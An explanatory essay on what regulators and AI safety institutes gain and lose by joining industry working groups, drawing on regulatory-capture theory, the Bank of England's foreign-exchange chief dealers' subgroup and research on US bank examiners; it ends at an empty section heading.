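# What regulators gain and lose by sitting inside industry AI working groups

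## What it means for a regulator to sit inside an industry group

An industry working group is a standing group, formal or informal, in which companies discuss or write practices for their own field. Currency dealers draw up codes of conduct in such groups, drug companies settle how to test medicines, and makers of toys and baby equipment write safety standards. Regulators, meaning public bodies with legal power to make or enforce rules on companies, often take part. In artificial intelligence (AI), the officials who take part come more often from an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on risk, than from a regulator. The companies they meet with are the labs, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

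Officials join these groups to learn and to influence what companies do. The persistent worry is that the companies will influence the officials instead.

### From observer to resident

Observers have the loosest form of participation, attending meetings to listen and gather information. A non-voting liaison may also speak at meetings of a private body's board or committee. For years the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) allowed its staff no more than this in the private committees that write safety standards for household goods, but the liaison's role was still substantial. According to the CPSC's *Final Rule to Amend 16 C.F.R. Part 1031* (2015), staff supported or monitored standards work on 83 products in fiscal year 2014. They provided figures on deaths and injuries, ran laboratory tests, and supplied draft wording, and they could respond to ballots with an "abstention with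 comment".

A regulator that joins as a voting member has the same say as any company. The White House's 2016 *Revised Circular A-119*, a statement of US government policy, told agency representatives to take part "on an equal basis with other members". It allowed them to vote and, if the members selected them, to serve as chair. A chair influences the timetable and runs the discussion. A convener has even more control, because it sets up the group and decides whom to invite.

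In a two-party working group, one agency meets one company. This stretches the idea of an industry group, but officials and companies use the form. Unlike in larger groups, no competitor or consumer advocate is there to dispute what the company reports. Regulators get closest to a company when they station staff on its premises. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, notes that the main regulator of a large US bank typically keeps a team on site.

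Scholars of enforcement use the term "relational distance" for how little officials and the people they oversee deal with each other. This distance shrinks along the scale, but formal rank is only a rough guide to it. A liaison who speaks to the same engineers every week may be closer to them than a chair who flies in twice a year.

### Why officials join and why others object

The most obvious reason for a regulator to join is that the companies know more. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, argues that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI sits almost entirely inside the firms that governments want to regulate. Public bodies cannot match private salaries, and intellectual property rights keep them from much of the technical detail. The CPSC gave a similar reason in consumer product safety, where it expected voting and leadership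 roles to give its staff better access to new technologies.

Companies can also adopt a practice long before a regulator could impose it. A standards committee may revise its text several times in a year, while a formal rule has to go through public notice and comment. US product safety regulators have a further reason to join early. Since 1981 Congress has required the CPSC to prefer a voluntary standard to a mandatory one if it would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry would comply. For durable infant and toddler products, Congress ordered the agency in 2008 to issue rules "substantially the same as" the voluntary standards, or stricter. An official who stays off the committee in such a field first sees the text after the companies have settled most of it.

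When the CPSC proposed in 2013 to let staff vote and hold leadership posts, its regulations already listed four dangers: the appearance of preferential treatment, loss of impartiality, damage to the agency's independence, and a real or apparent conflict of interest. One commenter doubted that any manufacturer would vote against a chair whose agency could open an enforcement case against the company, and predicted a "chilling effect" on discussion. Several feared that the agency would end up making rules in committee, without the public procedure that small businesses rely on to be heard.

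The Commission answered that its staff already argued openly in these meetings, that committees sometimes disregarded or outvoted them, and that the standards bodies' bylaws would bind an official serving as chair like anyone else. It also said that staff speak only for themselves and that their participation does not guarantee the Commission's support for the result. This answer is reasonable for an established body with written procedures and a right of challenge, but weaker for an informal group that an agency convenes itself, which may have no bylaws.

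The proposal was adopted. The rule includes voting membership among the permitted kinds of staff involvement, according to a copy that CustomsMobile, a website that reposts US regulations, checked in December 2025.

### Capture and its kinds

Many of the CPSC's commenters feared that officials would pressure companies, but a larger academic literature concerns companies' pressure on officials. Regulatory capture means steering a public body towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. Writers usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article that made the idea famous.

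In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can do things for a firm that it cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new rivals, holding back substitutes and fixing prices. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with the railways by serving two or more stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

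Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as requiring that the industry intends to push regulation away from the public interest and acts to do so. They think Stigler's willingness to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects makes capture much too easy to find, since almost any policy benefits somebody. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but some net benefit remains. A regulator whose judgement has shifted somewhat after years in a working group may therefore still be worth having.

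Cultural capture works without bribery or threats. Kwak identifies three mechanisms: regulators more readily accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, from people of higher status, and from people in their social circle. In 2010, for example, a bank executive mistook an official from a bank regulator for a visitor from the new consumer protection agency, and the official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

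Regular committee work could feed all three mechanisms, but it is hard to say when the result deserves to be called capture. Engstrom (2013) objected that capture defined as a "creeping colonization of ideas" starts to look like ordinary competition between ideas. An official who adopts the industry's view may simply have heard a good argument. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. The reply is that a government which guards only against material self-interest leaves all other channels of influence open, and industries have good reason to use them.

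Information capture is control through what officials are shown and how problems are framed. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses the term more narrowly, for control through an excess of information. In a typical case, companies send the Environmental Protection Agency so many letters, memoranda and technical comments on a pollution rule, all of which it must by law consider, that poorer groups give up trying to follow. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the companies have no plan to manipulate anyone. Von Knebel adds the opposite technique, in which a company passes on only selected evidence. This is probably the more serious problem for a small working group, since its members receive little that the companies have not chosen to bring.

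### Information, legitimacy and enforcement

Whether joining a group was worthwhile depends on three things. The first is information, meaning whether officials learned something they could not have learned from outside. Company briefings do not count if the same facts were available through inspections, published research or a legal demand for documents.

A body has legitimacy when the public, lawmakers and others outside it accept its decisions as rightful. The CPSC argued that its staff lent credibility to the standards they worked on, but an agency that lends credibility to a group also puts its own at risk. Von Knebel gives the example of the European Union's expert group on AI ethics guidelines, which had four ethicists among 52 members. Its guidelines won praise around the world, but critics called the process "ethics washing". Von Knebel observes that the perception of privileged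 access can do damage even without capture.

Later enforcement means whether the regulator, once it knew the members, opened cases against them, imposed penalties, refused approvals or wrote stricter rules. Membership may both strengthen and weaken enforcement, and a small model with invented numbers illustrates how.

Suppose that a regulator outside the group detects a breach with probability *p*, and acts on a breach it has detected with probability *e*. Inside the group the corresponding probabilities are *q* and *f*. The chance that a breach leads to punishment is then *p* × *e* outside and *q* × *f* inside, so joining raises deterrence only if

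*q* × *f* > *p* × *e*.

Suppose a regulator outside the group detects a violation with probability *p* = 0.2 and punishes a detected violation with probability *e* = 0.8, while inside the group these probabilities are *q* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2. Joining triples detection, but the chance of punishment falls from 0.16 to 0.12. The regulator's willingness to act could have fallen by up to two thirds, to about 0.27, without reducing the chance of punishment, but in this example it falls by three quarters.

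The fall in the expected fine may be enough to change what companies do. If the fine is seven times the gain from a breach, the expected fine is 1.12 times the gain while the regulator is outside the group and 0.84 times the gain once it has joined. A company that cares only about money would obey only in the first case.

Suppose there are 1,000 breaches. Outside the group, the regulator finds 200 and punishes 160, so it knowingly lets 40 pass. Inside, it finds 600 but punishes only 120, so it knowingly lets 480 pass. If those 480 cases came to light, they would considerably harm the regulator's legitimacy, even though it was better informed than it would have been outside the group.

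The model is crude. It treats the number of breaches as fixed, although one of the main arguments for joining is that better practices will prevent some of them. It also leaves out problems that a company quietly fixes after a word from an official. And *f* does not have to be lower than *e*, because better evidence could make a regulator more willing to act. Research on bank examiners offers some of the most direct evidence on whether closeness softens enforcement.

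### An AI safety institute is usually not a regulator

Most AI safety institutes test, publish and advise, but cannot fine a lab or order it to withhold a model. In the formal model, *e* and *f* are then both near zero, and the comparison is uninformative unless "acting" also includes steps such as publishing an unwelcome finding, warning ministers, or passing evidence to a body with legal powers.

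Lessons from regulators therefore apply only partly to an institute. An institute cannot impose fines, so any leniency would appear in which tests it chooses, how it words the results and whether it publishes them. A regulator with inspection powers can use them if a working group tells it too little, but an institute without such powers depends on what the lab agrees to show, which gives it a stronger motive to stay on good terms with the lab.

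*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all of these conditions, which adds to the difficulty. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of industry influence. The risks to legitimacy and to the quality of information therefore apply to an institute at least as strongly as to a regulator, but an institute can learn less from the record of fines and prosecutions.

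### Why cases are hard to read as proof

Officials choose which groups to join, and this alone biases most simple comparisons between groups with and without an official. CPSC staff may take part only in standards work that fits the agency's priorities, and a senior office approves each request to vote or lead. If staff join groups where injuries are worst, the products those groups cover will look more dangerous than the rest, even if the officials make them safer. If they join groups where manufacturers are cooperative, the bias is reversed. Companies also influence which groups officials chair, since a standards body has to offer an official the chair before the agency can accept it.

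Enforcement figures are no easier to interpret. In the worked example, an outsider would see punishments fall from 160 to 120, but couldn't tell from the count alone whether the regulator had failed by becoming less strict or had stayed as strict and succeeded in a period when companies committed a quarter fewer breaches.

Regulatory failures are also better documented than successes. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars know far more about how capture makes regulation fail than about the conditions under which regulation works. As an example of the low standard of proof for capture, they cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence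 of capture, but it is a prediction by an interested party and does not show what the commission went on to do.

Carpenter and Moss hold that a finding of capture requires a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Few case histories meet that standard. The intent requirement may also exclude some of what happens in working groups, where officials can drift towards the industry's view without anyone planning it. Kwak himself granted in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on social ties are scarce.

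Agencies sometimes have the evidence but keep it internal. When the CPSC's commissioners took up the rule on voting and leadership, they ordered staff to assess the agency's standards work, including its voting and leadership activities, after 14 months. The CPSC's *Commission Meeting Minutes* record that they adopted the order unanimously, after agreeing to mark the report "For Official Use Only".

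## The Bank of England and the currency dealers' committee

The Bank of England has run a standing committee with participants in the currency market since 1973. In 2008 the official who chaired one of its subgroups learned that dealers at rival banks were comparing their order books in chat rooms shortly before a daily benchmark price was set. He thought this looked bad and told the dealers so, but over the next five years he never reported his concerns to his superiors or to the regulator. In November 2014 the regulator fined five banks more than £1.1 billion for failing to control traders who had misused such conversations.

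Outsiders can rarely find out what an official heard in a working group. In this case they can, because the Bank hired a barrister, Lord Grabiner, to review its staff's messages and telephone calls. His 2014 report, *Bank of England Foreign Exchange Market Investigation*, sets out who knew what and includes long transcripts.

### A committee for talking to the market

The Foreign Exchange Joint Standing Committee brought together senior staff from large banks, brokers and trade associations. Between 2005 and 2013, the years Grabiner examined, it met six times a year, and the Bank's head of foreign exchange chaired it. It helped maintain the Non-Investment Products (NIPs) code, a voluntary code of conduct for wholesale dealing. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated banks' conduct, had a seat.

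The chief dealers' subgroup, which began in 2005, was smaller and less formal. Its members were currency traders from the banks, and the Bank's chief dealer, Martin Mallett, chaired it. Grabiner told MPs in January 2015 that the subgroup met about four times a year, usually over lunch in a City restaurant or at one of the banks (House of Commons Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2015).

For the Bank, a main purpose of these lunches was to gather market intelligence, the information about financial markets that helps it set interest rates and watch for threats to financial stability. Its demand for this information had grown substantially from about 2002. Mallett collected it for currencies on top of his ordinary job of overseeing the desk that bought foreign currency for government departments and other clients. He had no power to discipline anyone at the lunches, and in that respect he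 was closer to the staff of an AI safety institute than to a regulator.

### What a fix is, and why dealers compared positions

Currency prices change all day, but many clients want a single price that everyone accepts. A fix is a published benchmark rate for a particular moment. The most common one, the WM/Reuters 4pm London fix, was calculated from trades within 30 seconds either side of 4pm. Funds that track a share index like to trade at this rate because the index uses it, and any other rate would make their returns differ from the index's.

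Suppose that at 3.30pm an asset manager asks a bank to change £100 million into dollars at that day's 4pm rate. The bank has agreed to a price that nobody yet knows, and it may lose money if it cannot get the same price in the market. It can reduce this risk by offsetting its clients' orders against each other. In Grabiner's example, two clients of Bank 1 each want to sell £100 million and a third wants to buy £150 million. The £50 million by which sales exceed purchases is the bank's net fix position.

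Bank 2 has the opposite remainder and needs to buy £50 million. If the two banks tell each other, Bank 1 can sell Bank 2 the £50 million at whatever the fix turns out to be. Neither makes a profit or a loss on the deal, and neither has to trade the amount in the market at 4pm. Dealers called this matching. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over from the FSA in April 2013, accepted that matching is not necessarily wrong.

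The conversation reveals each bank's position even when the positions do not match. If Bank 2 also needs to sell £50 million, both banks know that at least £100 million of selling is coming. Each can sell early, before the price falls, or the two can time their selling to push the fix down. To use invented numbers, a bank that sells £50 million at an average of $1.6010 and then pays its clients the fix of $1.6000 keeps $50,000.

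The FCA found traders attempting this kind of manipulation. They shared client information in closed groups with names such as "the 3 musketeers" and "the A-team". Sometimes they also handed their orders to one trader to give him more influence over the fix, which they called "giving you the ammo".

### What the chief dealer heard, 2006 to 2013

The subgroup first discussed fixes in July 2006, when its minutes mentioned "attempts to move the market around popular fixing times". The Bank released these minutes in March 2014, and the BBC's *Bank of England in shake-up after rate manipulation criticism* described them as suggesting that some officials had known of manipulation. Grabiner thought the dealers had been complaining about outsiders, such as hedge funds, who bet on the fix without client orders to fill. Such betting is not necessarily improper. In October 2006 the dealers complained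 again, this time about how the fixes were calculated, and Mallett promised to invite a speaker from a benchmark firm, who came 21 months later.

At the important meeting, on 16 May 2008, members discussed the lack of transparency in some benchmark methods, according to the minutes. The dealers' private messages give more detail. Mallett wrote within hours that he had been "in preach mode". Three days later Niall O'Riordan, a dealer at the Swiss bank UBS, told a contact that the Bank was worried about banks' open discussions of the fix, and told his superior that the Bank thought the FSA might take an interest. On 1 July Mallett complained in an email to a former chief dealer that some banks were "huddling" in a chat room to match their positions. Grabiner concluded that Mallett and his deputy, James O'Connor, knew about the practice by May 2008.

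In October 2011 a trader rang Mallett to say that some banks were placing orders with no real client interest behind them, to build up a position and "bully the fix". Mallett replied, "Well that's market manipulation isn't it?" and the trader said, "Yep absolutely." Grabiner thought the trader's explanation was unclear and that neither Mallett nor O'Connor, who was listening in, had understood it, so he did not criticise them for taking it no further. Jesse Norman, an MP on the Treasury Committee, argued that the words were plain. Grabiner admitted that he had only read the transcript, but he later listened to the recording and did not change his view. Norman's argument is stronger, because an official who asks whether he is hearing about manipulation, and is told yes, has a reason to ring back even if the rest of the call was muddled.

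O'Riordan rang Mallett on 19 March 2012 because his manager was worried about "shenanigans" around the 4pm fix. Traders at several banks had recently been caught up in the scandal over Libor, an interest-rate benchmark, and UBS was nervous. He asked about a chat in which three banks state their positions and find that they are all in the same direction. Mallett answered that regulators "would be uncomfortable with it" if they knew, that it was in a "shadowy darky murky area", and that it raised competition questions. He offered to put it on the agenda of the subgroup and perhaps of the main committee.

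The issue reached the subgroup on 23 April. The minutes mention only a "brief discussion on extra levels of compliance". Grabiner established from interviews that some banks had barred their dealers from any talk about fix positions while others had no rule. Mallett told the dealers that this was for each bank to decide and that he saw no need to take it to the main committee. Those present disagreed about whether he had also said he would leave the conversation out of the minutes.

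On 28 November 2012 a market commentator told Mallett of a rumour that regulators were looking at the WM/Reuters fix. Mallett spoke of a "fine line" between chattiness and collusion, and said he would be disappointed if they were not. By then he was hoping for an investigation that he could have prompted himself. In April 2013 he explained to a bank salesman how a dealing desk could exploit what it learned in a chat before the fix, and added, "That is collusion." He later told Grabiner that he had only been trying to provoke a reaction, but Grabiner was not convinced.

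Eight days after that call, Mallett and O'Connor sent their line manager, Michael Cross, a list he wanted for a talk, covering the currency-market risks that worried them. Fixings were third, as "still a source of scrutiny and risk for some". A market report that Mallett circulated on 17 May noted that banks were closing chat rooms to protect their reputations. Neither the list nor the report explained matching or indicated that Mallett thought it could be collusive.

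### The finding

Grabiner's team extracted 1.8 million documents and 87,000 telephone calls, and used search terms to choose which to examine. He took evidence from ten current or former Bank officials and 18 people who had attended the subgroup for the banks, three of whom answered in writing. The Bank's call recordings went back only to 2010, so the account of the May 2008 meeting relies on the minutes and a few messages.

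Grabiner found no evidence that any official had taken part in unlawful or improper behaviour, or that Mallett knew of specific instances of it. But Mallett had known about matching, had grown uneasy about it and had not passed his concerns to an appropriate person. Grabiner called this an "error of judgment", made without bad faith. He did not criticise O'Connor, who knew about matching but had shown no sign of worrying about it, or Mallett's superiors, whom nobody had told.

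The Bank dismissed Mallett on 11 November 2014, the day before it published the report. According to The New York Times' *Bank of England Officials Cleared of Wrongdoing in Currency Manipulation*, the Bank said it dismissed him for serious misconduct over its internal policies, unrelated to Grabiner's investigation. Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, told a second hearing in March 2015, also published as the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), that there had been at least 20 breaches. He said they included sharing a confidential Bank document with people in the market, and that none involved dishonesty. He added that, in his opinion, the errors Grabiner had uncovered would also have justified dismissal.

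### Why the information went nowhere

The Bank valued the subgroup for what dealers would tell it. Grabiner told MPs that the banks knew the Bank was not their regulator, and that they told it things they would not have told each other. An official who reported a dealer's remark to the FSA would have put that openness at risk.

There is no evidence that Mallett reasoned this way. Grabiner guessed that Mallett trusted his knowledge of the business and thought a market trading $5.3 trillion a day was too large to rig. But in his calls Mallett repeatedly defended the market's chattiness as a source of efficiency, and he told O'Riordan that the practice could give ammunition to people outside "our industry" who wanted to close it down. This is close to the group loyalty that Kwak described, although some fellow feeling is natural in a man who dealt currencies for a living. Cultural capture fits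 the case only loosely, because Mallett's opinion of matching was closer to a regulator's than a dealer's, and any loyalty to the dealers shows only in his silence.

Poor record-keeping made it easy to stay silent. The subgroup had no official note-taker, and Mallett's minutes sometimes appeared months after a meeting. Carney conceded that the main committee did not receive the minutes regularly and that somebody should have followed up. The dealers' banks kept no better records, and when Grabiner asked each one for its notes, he got almost nothing.

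Until August 2012 the Bank's only written rule on reporting concerns to superiors told the currency desk's staff to report possible "market abuse", a legal term that did not cover spot currency trading (exchanging one currency for another at today's rate). Prompted by Libor, the Bank then introduced a broader policy covering any suspected misconduct in financial markets. The calls of November 2012 and April 2013 came after this change, but Mallett still reported nothing. Unclear rules therefore explain his failure to report in the first four years better than in the last.

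Spot currency dealing was also outside the regulated perimeter (the activities for which a firm needs the regulator's permission), and another agency held the powers over banks, but neither fact was a real barrier. Authorised banks had a general duty to control their business properly, including unregulated activities that could damage the integrity of the financial system, and the FCA later based its fines on this duty. Mallett could have raised the matter at the main committee, which he regularly attended and where an FSA official also sat.

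In the detection-and-action model, the subgroup greatly improved the Bank's chance of noticing a problem, but the Bank's chance of acting on one stayed near zero because Mallett passed nothing on.

### Fines and lost trust

The FCA's investigation lasted 13 months and involved more than 70 enforcement staff. On 12 November 2014 it fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, the Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS a total of £1,114,918,000 for poor control over traders between January 2008 and October 2013. The total was after a 30% discount for settling early. UBS paid the most, £233.8 million, and HSBC the least, £216.4 million. American regulators imposed penalties of more than $2.1 billion on the same banks, and the Swiss regulator took 134 million francs from UBS. The FCA later fined Barclays £284,432,000, its largest penalty at that time.

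All six banks had sent a dealer to at least one of the subgroup meetings that Grabiner's team treated as key. The meeting at which Mallett "preached" fell in the fifth month of the period covered by the fines. Nobody can know whether alerting the FSA then would have stopped what followed, since matching was not itself an offence and Mallett did not know about the manipulation. But it would at least have given the FSA a reason to look into the chat rooms more than five years before the FCA did.

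The fines do not suggest that the regulator's seat on the main committee had made it lenient. The Bank, however, lost standing. In *Oral evidence* (2014), a Treasury Committee session on market reform held a week after the fines, the chairman remarked that some would say the Bank had "something of a mote in its own eye" on currency dealing. Carney told MPs in March 2015 that the Bank's reputation had "certainly taken a knock". Several MPs thought the timing of Mallett's dismissal made the damage worse, because it looked to outsiders like a convenient coincidence.

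Norman also asked a senior barrister, Charles Béar, whether the inquiry had been wide enough. In an opinion dated 2 March 2015, summarised by the law firm Fieldfisher, Béar accepted that Grabiner had answered the questions the Bank put to him, but called those questions "very low tests". They dealt with what officials had been involved in or aware of. Regulators of doctors and dentists also ask whether someone fell seriously short of professional standards, even in good faith, and Béar saw no reason to treat a central bank differently. He thought the Bank had not asked when an official who hears a warning has a duty to act, or what senior staff should have done to make sure everyone understood that duty.

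Carney and Anthony Habgood, chairman of the Bank's board, disagreed. Carney pointed out that the terms of reference covered awareness of the potential for manipulation, which he called a "very high bar", and that Grabiner had criticised Mallett on that ground. Habgood quoted the report's conclusion that, apart from the matters concerning Mallett, no official "was aware or should have been aware" of wrongdoing.

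The Bank's answer is sound for Mallett but weaker for the people above him. Grabiner cleared them because nobody had escalated the issue and it had not appeared in intelligence reports. Those reasons don't settle whether, as supervisors, they should have noticed that a subgroup chaired by their own chief dealer was producing late and nearly empty minutes. Grabiner told MPs that he had not looked at the Bank's governance structures.

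### What changed

Grabiner made three recommendations:

- The Bank should check that its new record-keeping rules would produce adequate minutes of meetings like the subgroup's, and that those minutes would reach the right people.
- Officials who work with the currency market should have continuing training in its code of conduct, since several whom he interviewed did not know key provisions.
- The Bank should explain publicly how it uses market intelligence, forbid trading on it in writing, and regularly review its escalation policy.

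In the Bank of England's *Oversight Committee publishes report on role of Bank officials* (2014), management promised to carry out all three in full. By March 2015 the Bank had trained more than 160 people in the NIPs code and published a charter on market intelligence. It had also asked staff in its markets division to declare any past signs of possible market abuse. They made 50 reports, and the Bank passed about 40 to the FCA. Carney attributed part of the number to a backlog, which suggests that Mallett was not the only official who had kept something to himself. The Bank also decided to move people between posts more often so that they would not grow too close to the market. An AI safety institute could copy measures such as written duties to report.

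The Bank lost some information because of the reforms. Several banks had stopped their dealers from using chat rooms or restricted what they could say there, and Grabiner expected the Bank's sources to "dry up". Carney thought the Bank still heard about the structural changes that matter for policy, but said it no longer learned who was trading around the 4pm fix. He put much of such detail "towards the gossip end of the spectrum". But talk about trading around the fix had first alerted Mallett.

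In 2017 central banks and market participants from many countries published the FX Global Code, which replaced the NIPs code for currency dealing and gives examples of what dealers may and may not tell each other. The code remains voluntary, and the Bank of England's *Minutes of the London FXJSC Main Committee Meeting* (2025) record that an international working group was still looking for ways to persuade more asset managers, hedge funds and companies to sign up. Two months later, the Bank of England's *Minutes of the London FXJSC Main Committee Meeting* (2026) noted that the FCA had again formally recognised the updated code.

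The Bank still chairs the committee, and the FCA attends. Legal and operations subcommittees report to the committee, and neither set of minutes mentions a chief dealers' subgroup. The minutes list attendees and name presenters, but they summarise the discussion after each presentation in a sentence or two. In September 2025, for example, members discussed what AI could mean for compliance at regulated firms, but the minutes include none of their views. The Bank published those minutes 74 days after the meeting, once members had approved them at the next one. It published the minutes of the 27 November 2025 meeting on 13 April 2026, 137 days later.

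## Bank examiners stationed inside banks

American bank examiners see far more of the companies they oversee than the Bank of England's chief dealer did. They spend weeks at a time in a bank's offices, and at the largest banks a team works there all year. Their agencies keep the rating from each examination, so economists can compare officials who were close to a bank with officials who were further away.

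### How examiners work

A US bank gets its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines federally chartered banks. State-chartered banks have two supervisors: their state's banking department and a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) for members of the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest.

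Banks send regulators their accounts every quarter, and examiners then visit to check them. The examiners read internal documents, review loans and question managers (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, *Inconsistent Regulators*, 2012 working paper, later revised and published). They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating is known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating raises the price of deposit insurance and can block a merger. In serious cases, the agency can order a bank to stop a practice, remove its senior managers or end its deposit insurance.

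Federal law requires examiners to visit a bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The median examination lasts 24 days (Correia, Luck and Verner, *Supervising Failing Banks*, 2025). Banks with assets of $10 billion or more face either regular joint examinations by several agencies or continuous examinations. Regulators keep resident teams at the largest banks because a bank with trading desks around the world can change its risks completely between annual visits, and a visiting team would spend much of its time relearning the business.

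Resident examiners are supervisors, not members of an industry working group. They have a legal right to see the bank's records, they meet the bank without rival companies in the room, and they are not expected to help write the industry's code of conduct. They will usually learn more than an official on a committee. Evidence about their leniency applies better to working groups than evidence about what they learn, because officials in both settings must judge people they deal with face to face. Even so, an examiner can resort to formal orders, which most committee members cannot.

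The best statistics also come mainly from banks too small to have a resident team. The studies comparing state and federal examiners largely cover community banks, and the main study of distance leaves out the ratings of the 10 to 15 largest institutions after 2018. These studies can show what happens when examiners visit more often or from nearby, but they provide little evidence about the effects of stationing them inside a bank for years.

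### What examiners learn up close

A rating combines public facts, private facts and the examiner's judgement. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, to separate the public facts from the rest. The data cover 25,245 examinations between 2005 and 2023. Only the Fed rates these companies, on a similar scale from 1 to 5.

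The researchers predicted each rating from the company's previous rating and five measures from its accounts: size, equity, securities, loans and profit. This model explained 72.5% of the variation in ratings. For companies traded on the stock market, adding 28 more accounting and market variables raised the share explained only from 67.6% to 71.0%.

They then subtracted the predicted rating, rounded to a whole number, from the actual one. If the model predicts 2.3 and the examiner gives a 3, the deviation is 3 − 2 = +1, one grade tougher than predicted. Private information can be good or bad, so the main tests use the size of the deviation, regardless of sign. The average size was 0.219. If every nonzero deviation were a single grade, the model would have mispredicted the rating in about 22 of every 100 examinations.

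Deviations were smaller when examiners had less private information to draw on:

| Situation | Fall in the average deviation, in grades | Fall as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's office more than 50 miles away, rather than under 25 | 0.033 | 15% |
| Examination done off site | 0.027 | 12% |
| More than 50 miles away and off site | about 0.07 | about a third |
| Company traded on the stock market | 0.042 | about 20% |

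Working off site made a difference mainly for privately held companies. Investors and analysts already publish a good deal about publicly traded companies, and examiners who visited those companies departed from the model only slightly more than examiners who worked off site.

These comparisons could mislead if the Fed sent nearby examiners to companies it was already worried about, so the researchers looked at companies that changed examiner. The effect of distance held up in this stricter test, but the effect of off-site work weakened, perhaps because few companies switched between on-site and off-site examination.

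However, a deviation from the predicted rating may reflect an examiner's temperament, or sympathy for the managers across the table, rather than information. Companies that received a rating one grade tougher than predicted had 5.9% fewer assets and more capital a year later, but a company would probably react to a bad rating even if it did not deserve one. The outcomes after lenient ratings are more informative. Bad loans, which averaged 1.3% of assets, rose by 0.1 percentage points after a rating one grade more lenient than predicted. They should not have risen if examiners had been lenient because they had seen good news in the files, so some of that leniency was probably a mistake, or gave the company room to take more risk.

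The tests for distance do not distinguish positive from negative deviations, so they cannot show whether nearby examiners were more lenient or stricter. They show only that nearby examiners relied less on public information.

Banks' accounts offer more direct evidence that examiners find things out. Correia and colleagues assembled data on more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023, when around 550 of the banks failed. Banks often correct accounts they have already filed, and they were much more likely to do so in the month of an examination. Among banks within a year of failure, 30% corrected their equity downwards in the quarter after an examination and only 2% corrected it upwards. Corrections were also more common after federal examinations than after state ones. Banks on this schedule know well in advance which examiners are coming, so the examiners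 must have caused at least some of the corrections.

Ratings also gave good warning of failure. Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never failed within three years, while 30% of those rated 5 did. This is partly because supervisors usually decide when to close a bank. Over longer periods, simple financial ratios predicted failure better than the ratings. Silicon Valley Bank was still rated 2, "satisfactory", before it collapsed in March 2023, and critics concluded that its supervisors had not understood its risks. Only 7% of failing banks were rated 2 or better in their final year. But because the ratings are confidential, the public mostly hears about supervisors' judgement when it was wrong.

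In 1983 a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost much of its staff. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The effect of bank supervision and examination on risk taking*, found that the associations it oversaw then took more risk than those elsewhere and were more likely to fail. Beyhaghi and colleagues report that Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found a similar result for banks whose regulators closed a nearby office.

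Banks behaved considerably worse after the examiners left, which suggests that closeness does more than make officials lenient. But both studies compare ordinary supervision with weak supervision, so they cannot show whether a resident team does better than a visiting one.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Banks usually have some choice of regulator, so a lenient regulator may simply attract weaker banks. A rule that Congress introduced in 1994 removes this problem for many state-chartered banks. To spare these banks two examinations a year, state and federal examiners take turns, on a 12- or 18-month schedule that neither the banks nor the examiners choose. Both therefore examine the same bank, and its condition should not be worse on average when the federal examiners arrive.

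Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners lowered bank ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. In a 2013 draft of the paper, which covers 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for the management component, which leaves the most to an examiner's judgement.

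States with a wider gap between federal and state examiners' ratings had more bank failures, and banks that in the past had received worse ratings from federal examiners than from state examiners were more likely to end up in severe distress. This suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh, but the study does not claim that state leniency caused the failures.

Correia and colleagues came closer to showing causation by studying the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis. Early in the crisis, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one. This timing had effects for years because overstretched supervisors then concentrated on the banks they had already marked as troubled. Banks that drew stricter supervision were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% failed. Supervisors closed them about a year sooner, and the resulting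 losses to the deposit insurance fund were around 9% lower relative to assets.

Stricter supervision also led the same banks to lend less and cut jobs and branches, and it probably prevented some lending that would have helped borrowers through the crisis. Agarwal and colleagues had found no effect on loan growth, but their comparison included ordinary years as well and covered only short spells under each regulator. On this evidence, the federal examiners recognised bad banks faster, but it is less clear whether this outweighed the lost credit.

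### What local ties explain

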